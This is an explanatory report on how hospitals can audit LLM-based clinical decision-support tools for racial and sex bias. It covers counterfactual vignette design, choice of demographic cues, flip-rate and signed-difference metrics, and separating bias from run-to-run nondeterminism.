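# Fairness audits of AI clinical decision-support tools before hospital use, and whether each model needs its own

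## Clinical decision-support tools and the meaning of a fairness audit

A clinical decision-support tool is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a risk score, a likely diagnosis or a suggested treatment. A fairness audit tests whether the tool's advice is equally good for patients of different race, sex or other identity. Many newer tools run on large language models, and hospitals can choose among dozens of these models. Hospitals therefore need to know whether each model needs its own audit before they rely on it, or whether evidence about its vendor, its model family or language models in general is enough.

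Language models are reaching hospitals mostly through the electronic health record, the software in which clinicians write notes and place orders. OpenAI connected ChatGPT to Epic, a widely used record system, with seven US hospitals and health systems as launch partners (OpenAI, 2026, *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT*). The connection lets the model read notes, medications, conditions and laboratory results but not change them (OpenAI, *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*). In December 2026 OpenEvidence, whose tool helps doctors search the medical literature, made its platform free to install in any US hospital's record system (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). Some hospitals run a model themselves. One European university hospital put the Chinese model Qwen3-235B on its own servers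 and had 1,028 users within five months (Yuksel, 2025, *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*).

### A risk score and a language-model assistant

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-studied risk score in this field. A commercial algorithm calculates the score from one year of a patient's insurance claims (age, sex, insurance type, diagnosis and procedure codes, medications, detailed costs). Health systems use it to pick patients for "high-risk care management", a program that gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. In the health system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, a score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward automatically, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's own doctor to consider it.

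AI Consult, by contrast, is a language-model assistant used at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Each time the clinician fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis, and moves on, the record system sends all of the visit's documentation so far to a general-purpose language model, along with a prompt containing a summary of the relevant guidelines and some worked examples. The model returns a color, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green means no concern, yellow is a warning that the clinician may open or ignore, and red is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

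Clinicians do act on this advice, at least in part. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of AI Consult with 9,691 patients. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and found that clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The tool improved the quality of clinicians' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans, but the trial found no significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days.

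The two tools pose different problems for an auditor. The risk score's inputs are a fixed list, and its output is a number that the auditor can compare with later outcomes for thousands of patients. With the assistant, anything in the note might affect the answer, including a name, a turn of phrase or a remark about housing. Penda removes names and other identifiers before the model sees the record, which helps but may not hide every demographic clue. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite research in which the prose of de-identified résumés still revealed demographic identity. The assistant's output is also text, so the auditor must first reduce it to something countable, such as the color of the alert or whether the model recommends an opioid. A language model may also answer the same note differently on a second run,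 an effect that Bellibatlu (2026) measured for clinical tools in *Instability Floors*.

### The algorithm that predicted cost

The risk score was meant to find patients with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

Predicting cost was a defensible choice because sicker people do cost more on average, insurance claims record costs precisely, and one aim of the program was to save money. It was also the norm across the industry, in commercial, non-profit and government tools. But a person can need care without receiving it. If the gap between need and care received is wider for one group, cost data make its members look healthier than they are.

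Obermeyer and colleagues could check this because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later outcomes, which outside researchers rarely get. Their data covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Because a count of recorded diagnoses is only a stand-in for health, they also compared laboratory results and vital signs. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function.

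Judged by cost, the same scores showed little racial difference. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year, so an accurate forecast of spending understated how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, among them transport, work and childcare obligations, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

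To estimate what this did to enrollment, the researchers simulated a fairer list by repeatedly replacing the healthiest White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, again without race as an input, and varied only the target. The table shows their results for the top 3% of patients by predicted risk.

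| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients and modestly reduced the model's ability to find expensive patients. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined health with cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

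Doctors made the final enrollment decisions, but they corrected little of the tool's bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. The figure would have been 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had chosen the sickest. So a clinician's review gives some protection against a biased tool, but in this case the protection was weak.

### Equal treatment and equal performance

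Calling a tool fair can mean either of two things. The first is equal treatment, which means that the tool gives the same answer for two patients who differ only in identity. If f(x, a) is the tool's answer for a patient with clinical facts x and identity a, equal treatment requires f(x, a) = f(x, b) for every case x and every pair of identities a and b. This requirement makes sense only where identity has no medical bearing on the case. When pregnancy is a possible diagnosis, for example, the tool should take sex into account.

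The other is equal performance, which means the tool should be as accurate for one group of patients as for another. No single formula defines this. For a risk score, Obermeyer and colleagues asked whether patients with the same score R had the same average outcome Y whatever their race, or E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]. For a yes-or-no recommendation, researchers more often compare error rates. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* gives the usual definitions. "Equal opportunity" means that among patients who have the condition, the tool catches the same share in each group. "Equalized odds" adds that the tool must also raise false alarms at the same rate in each group. A tool generally cannot satisfy all of these measures at once, so an auditor has to choose among them.

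The cost algorithm met the standard of equal treatment by race, since race was not an input and changing it on a patient's file could not have changed the score. Its performance was still badly unequal because the claims history and the target introduced bias. An auditor who only swapped patients' identities would have passed it, as would one who tested it against cost, the wrong outcome, because the scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups.

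A language model could fail in the same way. Suppose an assistant gives identical answers to any two notes that differ only in the patient's race. If clinicians at a particular hospital write shorter and vaguer notes about some patients than about others, the assistant will have less information about those patients and will probably give worse advice about their care.

The reverse is also possible. Suppose a developer keeps the claims data, adds race as an input and trains the algorithm to predict illness. Black patients tend to be sicker than other patients with the same spending, so the algorithm would learn to score them higher. Two patients with identical claims but different races would then get different scores, which violates equal treatment, though the scores might well track illness equally closely in both groups. Deciding whether a hospital should want such a tool is hard and takes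 more than accuracy figures.

Equal treatment and equal performance also require different evidence. Anyone with a set of written cases and access to the model can test equal treatment before any patient is involved. Testing equal performance requires real records with known outcomes, and enough of them in every group to give a stable estimate. A small hospital may not have that many.

### General claims and per-model audits

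A general fairness claim is a statement that a whole set of products or models is fair or biased, made without testing the model in question. Such claims come at three levels.

Hospitals rely mostly on vendors' own evaluations of their tools. OpenAI reports that physicians rated 99.1% of ChatGPT's responses safe when it worked with connected health records, based on 4,363 ratings across 27 clinical uses. This is useful evidence about safety, but it isn't broken down by patient group, so it doesn't show that the tool is fair.

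Claims about a model family are similar. When OpenAI (2026) introduced its healthcare products in January, it said that they all ran on GPT-5.2 models, which had beaten earlier generations on HealthBench, a test designed by clinicians. The announcement contains no fairness result either. *HALF* (2025), a fairness evaluation covering several fields of use, makes a broader comparison and reports that closed models generally did better than open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. It also reports that models with little bias in one field often showed severe bias in another, so it is risky to assume that a family's good reputation in other fields applies to medicine.

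Other claims are about language models as a class. *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications* (Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues, 2025), a review of 38 studies, calls bias "pervasive" but adds that each model has its own bias profile.

General claims about bias in a class of models can help a hospital decide what to test for. The best case for them comes from outside medicine. In *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), language models from five providers decided how much to invest in startups. In all 16 rounds of testing, founders from elite universities received more money than otherwise identical founders. Facchini concludes that this bias is a property of the whole class and recommends auditing classes of models instead of single ones. But the size of the advantage varied from model to model, and a hospital deciding whether a difference between patients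 is small enough to accept needs to know its size in the model it plans to use.

A per-model audit tests the fairness of the particular model that a hospital intends to use. The same model can behave differently under different settings, so the hospital is really using a deployed configuration, which is the model together with its version, numeric precision, sampling settings, prompt and connected data. In the Kenyan trial, the configuration was the May 2025 release of GPT-4o with a low randomness setting, a cap on answer length and a fixed prompt. AI Consult is designed so that Penda can easily substitute any other model. The statement "AI Consult is fair" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the configuration, and Agweyu and colleagues caution that their results are specific to one model version.

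### The policy question

The question is whether the law should bar a hospital from using a clinical decision-support tool on patients until the specific model, in the configuration the hospital will run, has passed a fairness audit. Any such rule has to specify who does the testing, what they test, which event the test must come before, and what happens if the tool fails.

Existing proposals and laws differ on these points. Suenghataiphorn and colleagues suggest certification, in which developers would show that their models meet fairness standards before clinical use. Young and Matthews want each deployed configuration tested, which would require the hospital's involvement because only the hospital knows its final prompt and data. Facchini proposes that changes to a model, and not only its first use, trigger audits. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission an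 independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and each audit is valid for up to a year.

The timing of an audit matters because hospitals have often adopted tools before testing them. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score for a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. This finding concerned accuracy rather than fairness, but clinicians had not noticed the problem because they see alerts one patient at a time. A difference between groups of patients would be even harder to notice at the bedside.

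The consequence of failing an audit is the easiest term for a proposal to leave vague. A regulator could keep the tool out of use until the developer fixes it and it passes a second test, allow it only for the tasks on which it passed, or merely require the hospital to publish the result and let its managers decide whether to use the tool. People may call any of these a mandatory audit, but passing is a condition of use only if the rule keeps a failing tool away from patients.

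## How an audit changes the patient's described identity and compares the answers

A counterfactual audit tests whether a model treats patients equally. The auditor gives the model the same patient case several times, changing only the patient's described identity, and compares the answers. Young and Matthews trace the method to labor economics, where researchers sent employers identical résumés under different names and found that White-sounding names drew more callbacks than Black-sounding ones.

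### The steps of a counterfactual audit

The auditor first chooses a clinical decision that the tool will influence and that should not depend on the patient's identity. The decision should also leave room for judgment, since a model is unlikely to show bias where the facts determine the answer. Young and Matthews chose the treatment of acute pain. No laboratory test measures pain, so clinicians rely on what the patient says and does, and many studies have found that US clinicians give patients from racial minorities less pain relief than White patients. A model could have learned the same pattern from medical text. The auditor should also decide in advance which patient groups to compare, as *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of evaluation methods, recommends. Someone who searches through enough subgroups afterward will usually find a difference between some of them.

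Next, the auditor needs vignettes. Young and Matthews wrote six with the help of a language model, on conditions including a kidney stone, a broken thigh bone and a migraine, but no clinician reviewed them. They took another 50 from Q-Pain, a public set written by a clinician. Other auditors adapt real hospital records or use exam questions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) drew 150 questions from a collection based on the US medical licensing exam. Exam questions are convenient because each has a known answer, but some are unsuitable, such as one of the 150 that was about the statistics of a lymphoma study and described no individual patient.

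Small details in a vignette can determine whether the test works. In Young and Matthews's pilot, each case included the patient's self-reported pain score, such as 9 out of 10, and the models anchored on that number. Young and Matthews replaced the score with a description of behavior that the models had to interpret, such as pacing the room or lying still in the dark.

The auditor then chooses a reference patient. Young and Matthews used a White man and compared seven other identities with him on the same case. The reference is only a point of comparison, and the model's answers for him may also be poor.

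Purkayastha and colleagues used a different baseline, the original question with no added description. They placed a sentence such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of each question and counted how often the answer changed. Across six models and six identities, it changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). The added sentence could also change the patient's age, because the software inserted an age of 45 whenever the question did not open with an age, even if the case was about a newborn. An answer could have changed because of the patient's race, the wrong age or the awkward sentence, and Purkayastha and colleagues describe the test as a stress test rather than a clean causal experiment. Comparing the described patients with each other would have removed much of this problem, since they all had the same age and awkward sentence.

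With the reference fixed, the auditor writes the other versions of each case, changing only the patient's described identity. Young and Matthews's kidney stone case has eight versions, in which the patient is a 38-year-old man or woman of one of four races. The pain in the side, the pulse, the blood pressure and the blood in the urine are the same in all eight. Auditors can easily break this rule by accident. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) report in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that they did so in one of their side tests, where different racial groups had different job applications. When they corrected this, an apparent racial difference of 0.32 shrank to 0.01.

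The auditor then runs every version through the model more than once, with the same prompt and settings, because a language model's answers vary by chance. On the Q-Pain cases, Young and Matthews ran 50 vignettes three times for each combination of eight identities and two ways of signaling identity, a total of 2,400 requests per model configuration. They used their own short prompt, so their results describe the models under that prompt. An audit of a deployed configuration would have to use the hospital's prompt.

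Finally, the auditor codes each answer so it can be counted. Young and Matthews required the model to give a pain score from 0 to 10 and choose one of four classes of painkiller. They coded "strong opioid" as yes and the other three classes as no. They also counted unusable answers and checked whether these were more common for some identities, because discarding them without reporting them could hide a real difference.

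Coding also requires deciding which answer counts as more care, which can be contentious. *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary from UCSF CODEX, a research center at the University of California, San Francisco, describes an audit of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures and mental health evaluations more often for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, even when these were not clinically necessary. An auditor who codes every extra procedure as better care would record these recommendations as favorable treatment, though many of the patients would disagree.

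### Flip rate and signed difference

Two numbers summarize the comparison. Let y(i, a) equal 1 if the model recommends the treatment for a patient of identity a in case i, and 0 if it does not. Let r be the reference identity and n the number of cases. Then:

Flip rate = (1/n) × Σ |y(i, a) − y(i, r)|

Signed difference = (1/n) × Σ [y(i, a) − y(i, r)]

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the decision changes, in either direction. The signed difference is the comparison group's treatment rate minus the reference group's, so changes in opposite directions cancel out.

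In an invented example, a hospital tests an assistant that recommends for or against a strong painkiller. The hospital runs the same 200 cases twice, describing the patient first as a man and then as a woman. The assistant recommends the drug for the man in 100 cases. In 30 of the 200 cases, it gives a different answer for the woman.

| | Woman loses the drug | Woman gains the drug | Rate for women | Flip rate | Signed difference |
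|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 22 cases | 8 cases | 43% | 15% | −7 points |
| Model B | 15 cases | 15 cases | 50% | 15% | 0 |

A hospital that looked only at the flip rate would judge these models equally good, although Model A gives women less pain relief overall and Model B does not. If it looked only at the signed difference, it would miss that Model B changes its decision in 30 cases.

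Model B might be erratic, in which case it would also change many answers when rerun on an unedited note. Young and Matthews complain that auditors rarely report how often this happens, so readers have no baseline for judging a flip rate. But the signed difference can also be zero because two real biases cancel out. For example, if all 15 women who lost the drug had fractures and all 15 who gained it had migraines, the model would be undertreating women with fractures and perhaps overtreating women with migraines. To detect this, the auditor has to calculate the signed difference separately for each type of case, which requires enough cases of each type.

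When an exam answer changes from option A to option C, the patient has not received more or less of anything, so the auditor can report a flip rate but no signed difference. For a numerical answer such as a pain score, the auditor averages the differences between paired scores. All of these calculations measure only whether the two patients got the same answer, not which answer was right or whether a medical reason justified the difference.

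### Stated labels, names and dialect

The auditor also has to decide how to convey the patient's identity to the model. The simplest way is to state it, as in "a 38-year-old Black woman". The model can hardly miss this, but developers train models to respond carefully when race comes up, so a stated label may produce unusually guarded answers. A name such as Lakisha Washington is less conspicuous, but it may also suggest social class, and the model may not connect it with race.

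In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether these cues are interchangeable, using 14.8 million prompts and three models. The prompts were requests for advice about health, salaries and the law. In one, a user who has had unexplained weight loss for two days wants to know whether to see a doctor. The researchers signaled that the user was Black or White, and male or female, through an explicit label, a first name or earlier conversations with real people from that group. For race, they also rewrote the request in African American English.

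The researchers measured how far each cue moved the model's answer to each question from its answer without a cue, then correlated these shifts. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues moved the answers in the same pattern. For cues signaling the same race, names and explicit labels agreed fairly well, at about 0.84. Conversation history correlated with the other kinds of cue at about 0.7, and dialect at only 0.49. Overall, the way the auditor signaled identity affected the answers more than the identity itself did. The correlation was 0.98 between Black and White cues of the same kind, but 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same race.

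The choice of cue can reverse an audit's conclusion. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic that Tonneau and colleagues tested, at least two cues gave racial differences in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The researchers then used the direction that most cues supported as the benchmark for each combination. By that standard, an audit with a single cue would have got the direction wrong 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority is not necessarily right, but an auditor using only one cue would not know that other cues gave different results.

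One reason for the disagreement is that the models often failed to infer race from the cue. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users in 99.3% of prompts with an explicit label, 9.7% of those with dialect, and 8.6% to 35.6% of those with names. If an audit uses names and finds no bias, the model may not have associated the names with a race.

A cue can also change the answers without revealing race to the model. OLMo2, a small open model, never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet it showed the largest dialect differences of the three models. It may have been reacting to the sentence structure or vocabulary. An auditor studying what the model has learned about race might regard this as contamination, but a patient could still get worse advice because of how they write.

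Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting the result for each one instead of a single average. For a hospital, the realistic cues are those that will reach the model. Penda Health removes names before its model sees a record, so an audit based on names would be of little use for its tool. References to a patient's neighborhood or language would be better cues to test. Dialect matters a great deal for a tool that drafts replies to patients, because it reads their own words, but it would rarely appear in a doctor's note except in quotations.

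An auditor who uses names needs several for each group. With only one, the auditor can't tell whether the model is responding to the group or to something specific to that name, such as a famous person who shares it. Young and Matthews used two names for each identity on their own cases and ten on the Q-Pain cases. Longer lists seem to prevent individual names from skewing the results. Tonneau and colleagues drew 50 names per group from each of three sources with little overlap, and the three lists produced almost identical patterns of answers. However, longer lists don't remove the influence of social class, which can affect every name on a list.

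### Rating, ranking and list order

An auditor can have the model judge patients one at a time or rank several together, and the two methods may give different results. In Lukk's study of charitable aid, the same models favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The cases differed only in the person's name, drawn from a list of 40 covering four races and both sexes. Each model rated people from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions (in triage, whether to escalate the case) and ranked people in groups of four. The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference after correction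 for the number of tests.

For a hospital, the results on triage are weaker than this summary suggests. Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a rating difference as large as Lukk's in all three fields, but they could rule out a ranking difference as large as Lukk's only in hiring. In triage, their ranking test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 places or more, while Lukk's largest ranking effect was 0.067 places. A model could therefore rank some patients slightly lower because of their names and still pass this test. Names were also the only cue, and the researchers did not measure whether the models associated them with race.

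List order, however, did affect the rankings. The person listed first gained 0.11 places on average, an effect of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the same rankings. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that list order matters more than race or sex, but an auditor who always listed the White patient first could easily mistake the effect of list order for an effect of race. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by putting each race in each position equally often.

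Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models can usually tell when they are being audited. When the four people in a group had identical files and different names, the models always ranked them equal. Later asked to describe the purpose of the request in their own words, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The ties may be a sensible response to identical files rather than a sign of a hidden preference, since the models also ranked people equal when the files differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, and called those requests fairness tests just as often. To learn anything from the rankings, the researchers had to vary the quality of the files as well, which made the test less obvious. In that version, the models volunteered that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time.

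Vohra and Ravikiran recommend that auditors use several formats and include a planted control, a known bias added to the data to check whether the analysis detects it. When they planted a difference of 0.50 places in the triage rankings, they recovered 0.48. Planted differences of 0.05 and 0.10 were too close to zero for the test to detect reliably. A hospital can therefore use a planted control to learn how large a bias its audit could have missed. It should also test the tool in the format it will use. AI Consult evaluates one visit at a time, so ranking is irrelevant to it, but a tool that orders a waiting list has to be tested on lists.

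### Answers in free text

Most clinical assistants answer in sentences, so two answers that recommend the same treatment can still differ in many ways. One might be warmer, mention a specialist or suggest that the patient is unlikely to take the medication. An auditor who records both answers only as "opioid: yes" will miss these differences.

Chen and Alsentzer (2025), in *Redefining Bias Audits for Generative AI in Health Care*, argue that traditional audits are inadequate for complex text inputs and humanlike answers. They propose guidelines for categorizing and detecting possible biases, and apply the guidelines to two systems already in use, a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages and a mental health chatbot. In both, the text is part of the care. A curt reply might discourage a patient from writing again, even if its medical content is correct.

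A five-step framework for hospitals, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, puts more weight on preparation. The hospital first involves stakeholders, then calibrates the model to its own patient population and tests it on clinically relevant scenarios. Local preparation matters for free text because someone has to decide which differences in wording are important, and these may not be the same in a pain clinic as in a maternity ward.

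These proposals don't settle how to score the text. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality*, a study of a language model's answers about nursing care, combines a count of the themes in the answers for each group with experts' ratings of clinical quality. Either measurement can mislead on its own. A model might mention emotional support more often for women, which would show up in the count, without giving either sex worse care. It might also cover the same themes for everyone but give vaguer instructions to some patients, which only a reader with clinical knowledge would notice.

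Expert reading is slow, so some auditors use a second language model as the judge. Purkayastha and colleagues did this for the explanations given with each exam answer, because a model can keep the right answer and still add a stereotype, for example about whether the patient will follow the treatment. The automated judge raised 3,128 flags for stereotypes, but 1,932 of them fell into a category called "Other", and no clinician checked any of the flags. Such a judge may be good enough to pick out answers for a person to read, but its counts are weak evidence of bias unless people check them.

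### Adversarial questions judged by people

A counterfactual audit can detect bias only when the model treats two patients differently. Suppose a clinician asks the model why Black patients feel less pain than White patients. A good answer would correct this false premise. If the model explains the supposed difference instead, there is no answer about a second patient to compare it with.

Auditors can look for failures of this kind by asking adversarial questions, which are written to provoke them. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) introduces the best-known collection, EquityMedQA, which Google researchers created to test the company's medical models, Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2. Its seven sets of questions, some written by people and others generated by language models, cover weaknesses the researchers had already seen in Med-PaLM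 2 and health topics with known disparities.

The raters used three scoring guides. With the first, a rater read one answer and judged whether it contained bias. With the second, the rater compared two answers to the same question, for example one from a model and one from a physician. With the third, a counterfactual test, the rater read the answers to two questions that differed only in the person's identity or circumstances. The rater could then judge whether a difference between the answers was appropriate, which a flip rate does not show.

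The published version, *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, defines six kinds of bias for raters to look for:

- inaccurate information for some groups
- leaving out some groups' experiences
- stereotypes
- ignoring social causes of poor health
- accepting a biased premise
- advice that could withhold opportunities or resources from some groups

If a model answers that only older people are at risk of joint pain, the answer is inaccurate for young people. The model would probably give the same wrong answer whatever the patient's race, so a counterfactual audit that varied only race would miss the error.

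Pfohl and colleagues collected more than 17,000 ratings from 806 raters, including physicians, specialists in health equity and members of the public. They found that using several question sets, scoring guides and groups of raters exposed biases that a narrower evaluation could have missed. The method's main difficulty is that the verdict may depend on who does the rating, so a hospital that relies on three of its own doctors may approve a model that its patients would reject.

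Adversarial questions also can't show how often a tool will fail in ordinary use, because their writers chose them to cause trouble. A model that fails 20% of them might fail a far smaller share of routine requests. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their framework is not enough to establish whether using an AI system would lead to fairer health outcomes. Newer collections have the same limitation but cover more ways of provoking errors. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a set of 415 items. Physicians selected 304 of them from an earlier public collection, and three clinicians wrote the other 111. Some items change the patient's identity, while others change the style of language or are designed to trigger reasoning errors that human doctors are known to make.

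### Performance on real records

The other main alternative is to check the tool's accuracy for each group on past patients' records, as researchers did with the cost-based risk score. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of safety problems in medical AI, cites similar disparities in tools that read chest X-rays or predict whether a patient will return to the hospital.

Real records can reveal problems that edited vignettes don't contain. The same review gives the example of pulse oximeters, finger clips that estimate blood oxygen and more often miss dangerously low levels in Black patients. If a vignette in a counterfactual audit gives a reading of 94%, the Black and White patients both have that reading, and a model that gives them the same advice passes. On a real ward, the Black patient with that reading is more likely to have a lower true oxygen level, so the same advice may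 be wrong for him. An auditor could discover this only from records that include a more accurate blood test or the patient's later condition.

For language models, such evidence is still scarce. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 review that counted 4,609 studies of language models in medicine. Only 1,048 of them used data from real patients, and most of those were not fairness audits. Many hospitals also have incomplete or inaccurate records of patients' race and language, which makes it hard to sort patients into groups. The recorded outcome may also be biased, as costs were in the risk score.

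Real records are also less useful for identifying causes. If a tool makes more errors for Black patients, the reason might be the model's response to race, shorter notes, faulty measurements or a different mix of illnesses. To narrow this down, the auditor can combine the two methods by taking the notes on which the tool did worst, changing only the stated race and running them again. If the advice improves, the model is responding to the stated race, and a different model or prompt might help. If the advice stays the same, the auditor should look next at the notes and measurements the hospital gives the model.

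## Separating bias from a model's own random variation

Some flips in a counterfactual audit come from the model's random variation rather than the patient's identity. To tell the two apart, the auditor needs to know how often the model changes its answer when it is rerun on an identical note.

### Why the same prompt can produce different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory the same prompt should always produce the same answer, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains.

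In practice, a language model often gives different outputs for the same input, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server that runs a language model for many customers processes their requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when two are almost equally likely, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). A hospital using such a server can't control how many other customers are using it at the time.

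Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test of this effect. The researchers sent a Qwen3 model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and first diverged on his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, the modified software took 42 seconds to do what the standard version did in 26.

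A hospital that runs a model on its own servers could accept that delay to get repeatable answers, but one that rents access depends on what the vendor offers. Some vendors let customers fix the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that this makes the random draws repeatable but does not address rounding.

### Measuring the instability floor

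The instability floor is the share of repeated runs in which a model's decision changes although the input has not. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured it by taking a model through sixteen simulated hospital visits. In each visit, the model rated the patient's urgency, ordered tests, received results, decided about admission and intensive care, chose pain treatment and completed the paperwork. The researchers ran every visit ten times with the same patient description and scored six yes-or-no decisions.

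The model made six decisions on each of sixteen cases, ten times over. Each set of ten answers can be paired in 45 ways, which gave 4,320 comparisons in total. The two answers differed in 374 of them, or 8.7%. The rate of disagreement was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances. The prompt gave no criteria for that last decision, so a vague question may explain part of the variation. In 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, the model gave the same answer all ten times.

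The researchers then ran the same cases on five more models.

| Model | All six decisions | Intensive care | Any opioid | High urgency | Controlled-substance caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 0% | 1.3% | 0% | 10.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.7% | 2.1% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (first model tested) | 8.7% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 7.6% | 17.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 5.7% | 5.6% | 26.5% | 14.7% |
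| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 6.0% | 9.0% | 43.9% | 14.9% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.7% | 6.2% | 11.1% | 31.0% | 18.1% |

Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini are about the same size, yet they are at opposite ends of the table. Llama's urgency ratings changed in 43.9% of comparisons, close to the 50% that coin tosses would give. An auditor who used a floor measured on another model, or on another decision by the same model, could be badly wrong, which is a good reason to measure the floor for each model. However, sixteen cases give only rough estimates for single decisions. The models also ran at different default settings, and the researchers could not record those of the two Claude models, so the settings may explain some of the differences in the table.

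The floor depends on the temperature setting. At temperature zero, it fell to zero for three of the four models the researchers ran on their own computer and to 2.7% for the fourth, Phi-3 Mini. They ran a fifth model through the company Groq's servers, and its answers still differed in 2.3% of comparisons, down from 10% at temperature 1.

Auditing a model at temperature zero could give misleading results if the hospital uses a higher temperature. Suppose a model recommends an opioid for a man 49% of the time and for a woman 51% of the time. At temperature zero, it would never recommend the drug for the man and always recommend it for the woman, so a trivial difference would look extreme. If the rates were 60% and 90%, it would always recommend the drug for both patients, and a large difference would disappear.

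Running each case several times and taking the majority answer can also reduce the variation. For the first model, voting over three runs lowered the floor from 8.7% to 6.3%, and voting over five lowered it to 5.3%, a reduction of 39% (95% confidence interval 18% to 64%). Voting works well when a model gives the same answer to a case most of the time. If the answer is yes in 90% of runs, two single answers disagree 18% of the time, but two five-run majorities disagree less than 2% of the time. If the answer is yes in half the runs, the majority is also yes half the time, so voting doesn't reduce the disagreement.

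Voting also changes the size of a disparity. With five votes, a 10-point gap between rates of 5% and 15% shrinks to about 2.5 points, while one between 50% and 60% grows to about 18 points. An audit should therefore use voting only if the hospital's tool does.

### Why a real disparity barely raises the flip rate

Knowing the floor can prevent false accusations. In a small pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, changing the reference patient to a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions. This might have passed for evidence of bias if the researchers had not also rerun the reference patient unchanged, which changed 5 of 24. (The comparison is rough, because they had accidentally reworded one of the reference patient's prompts.)

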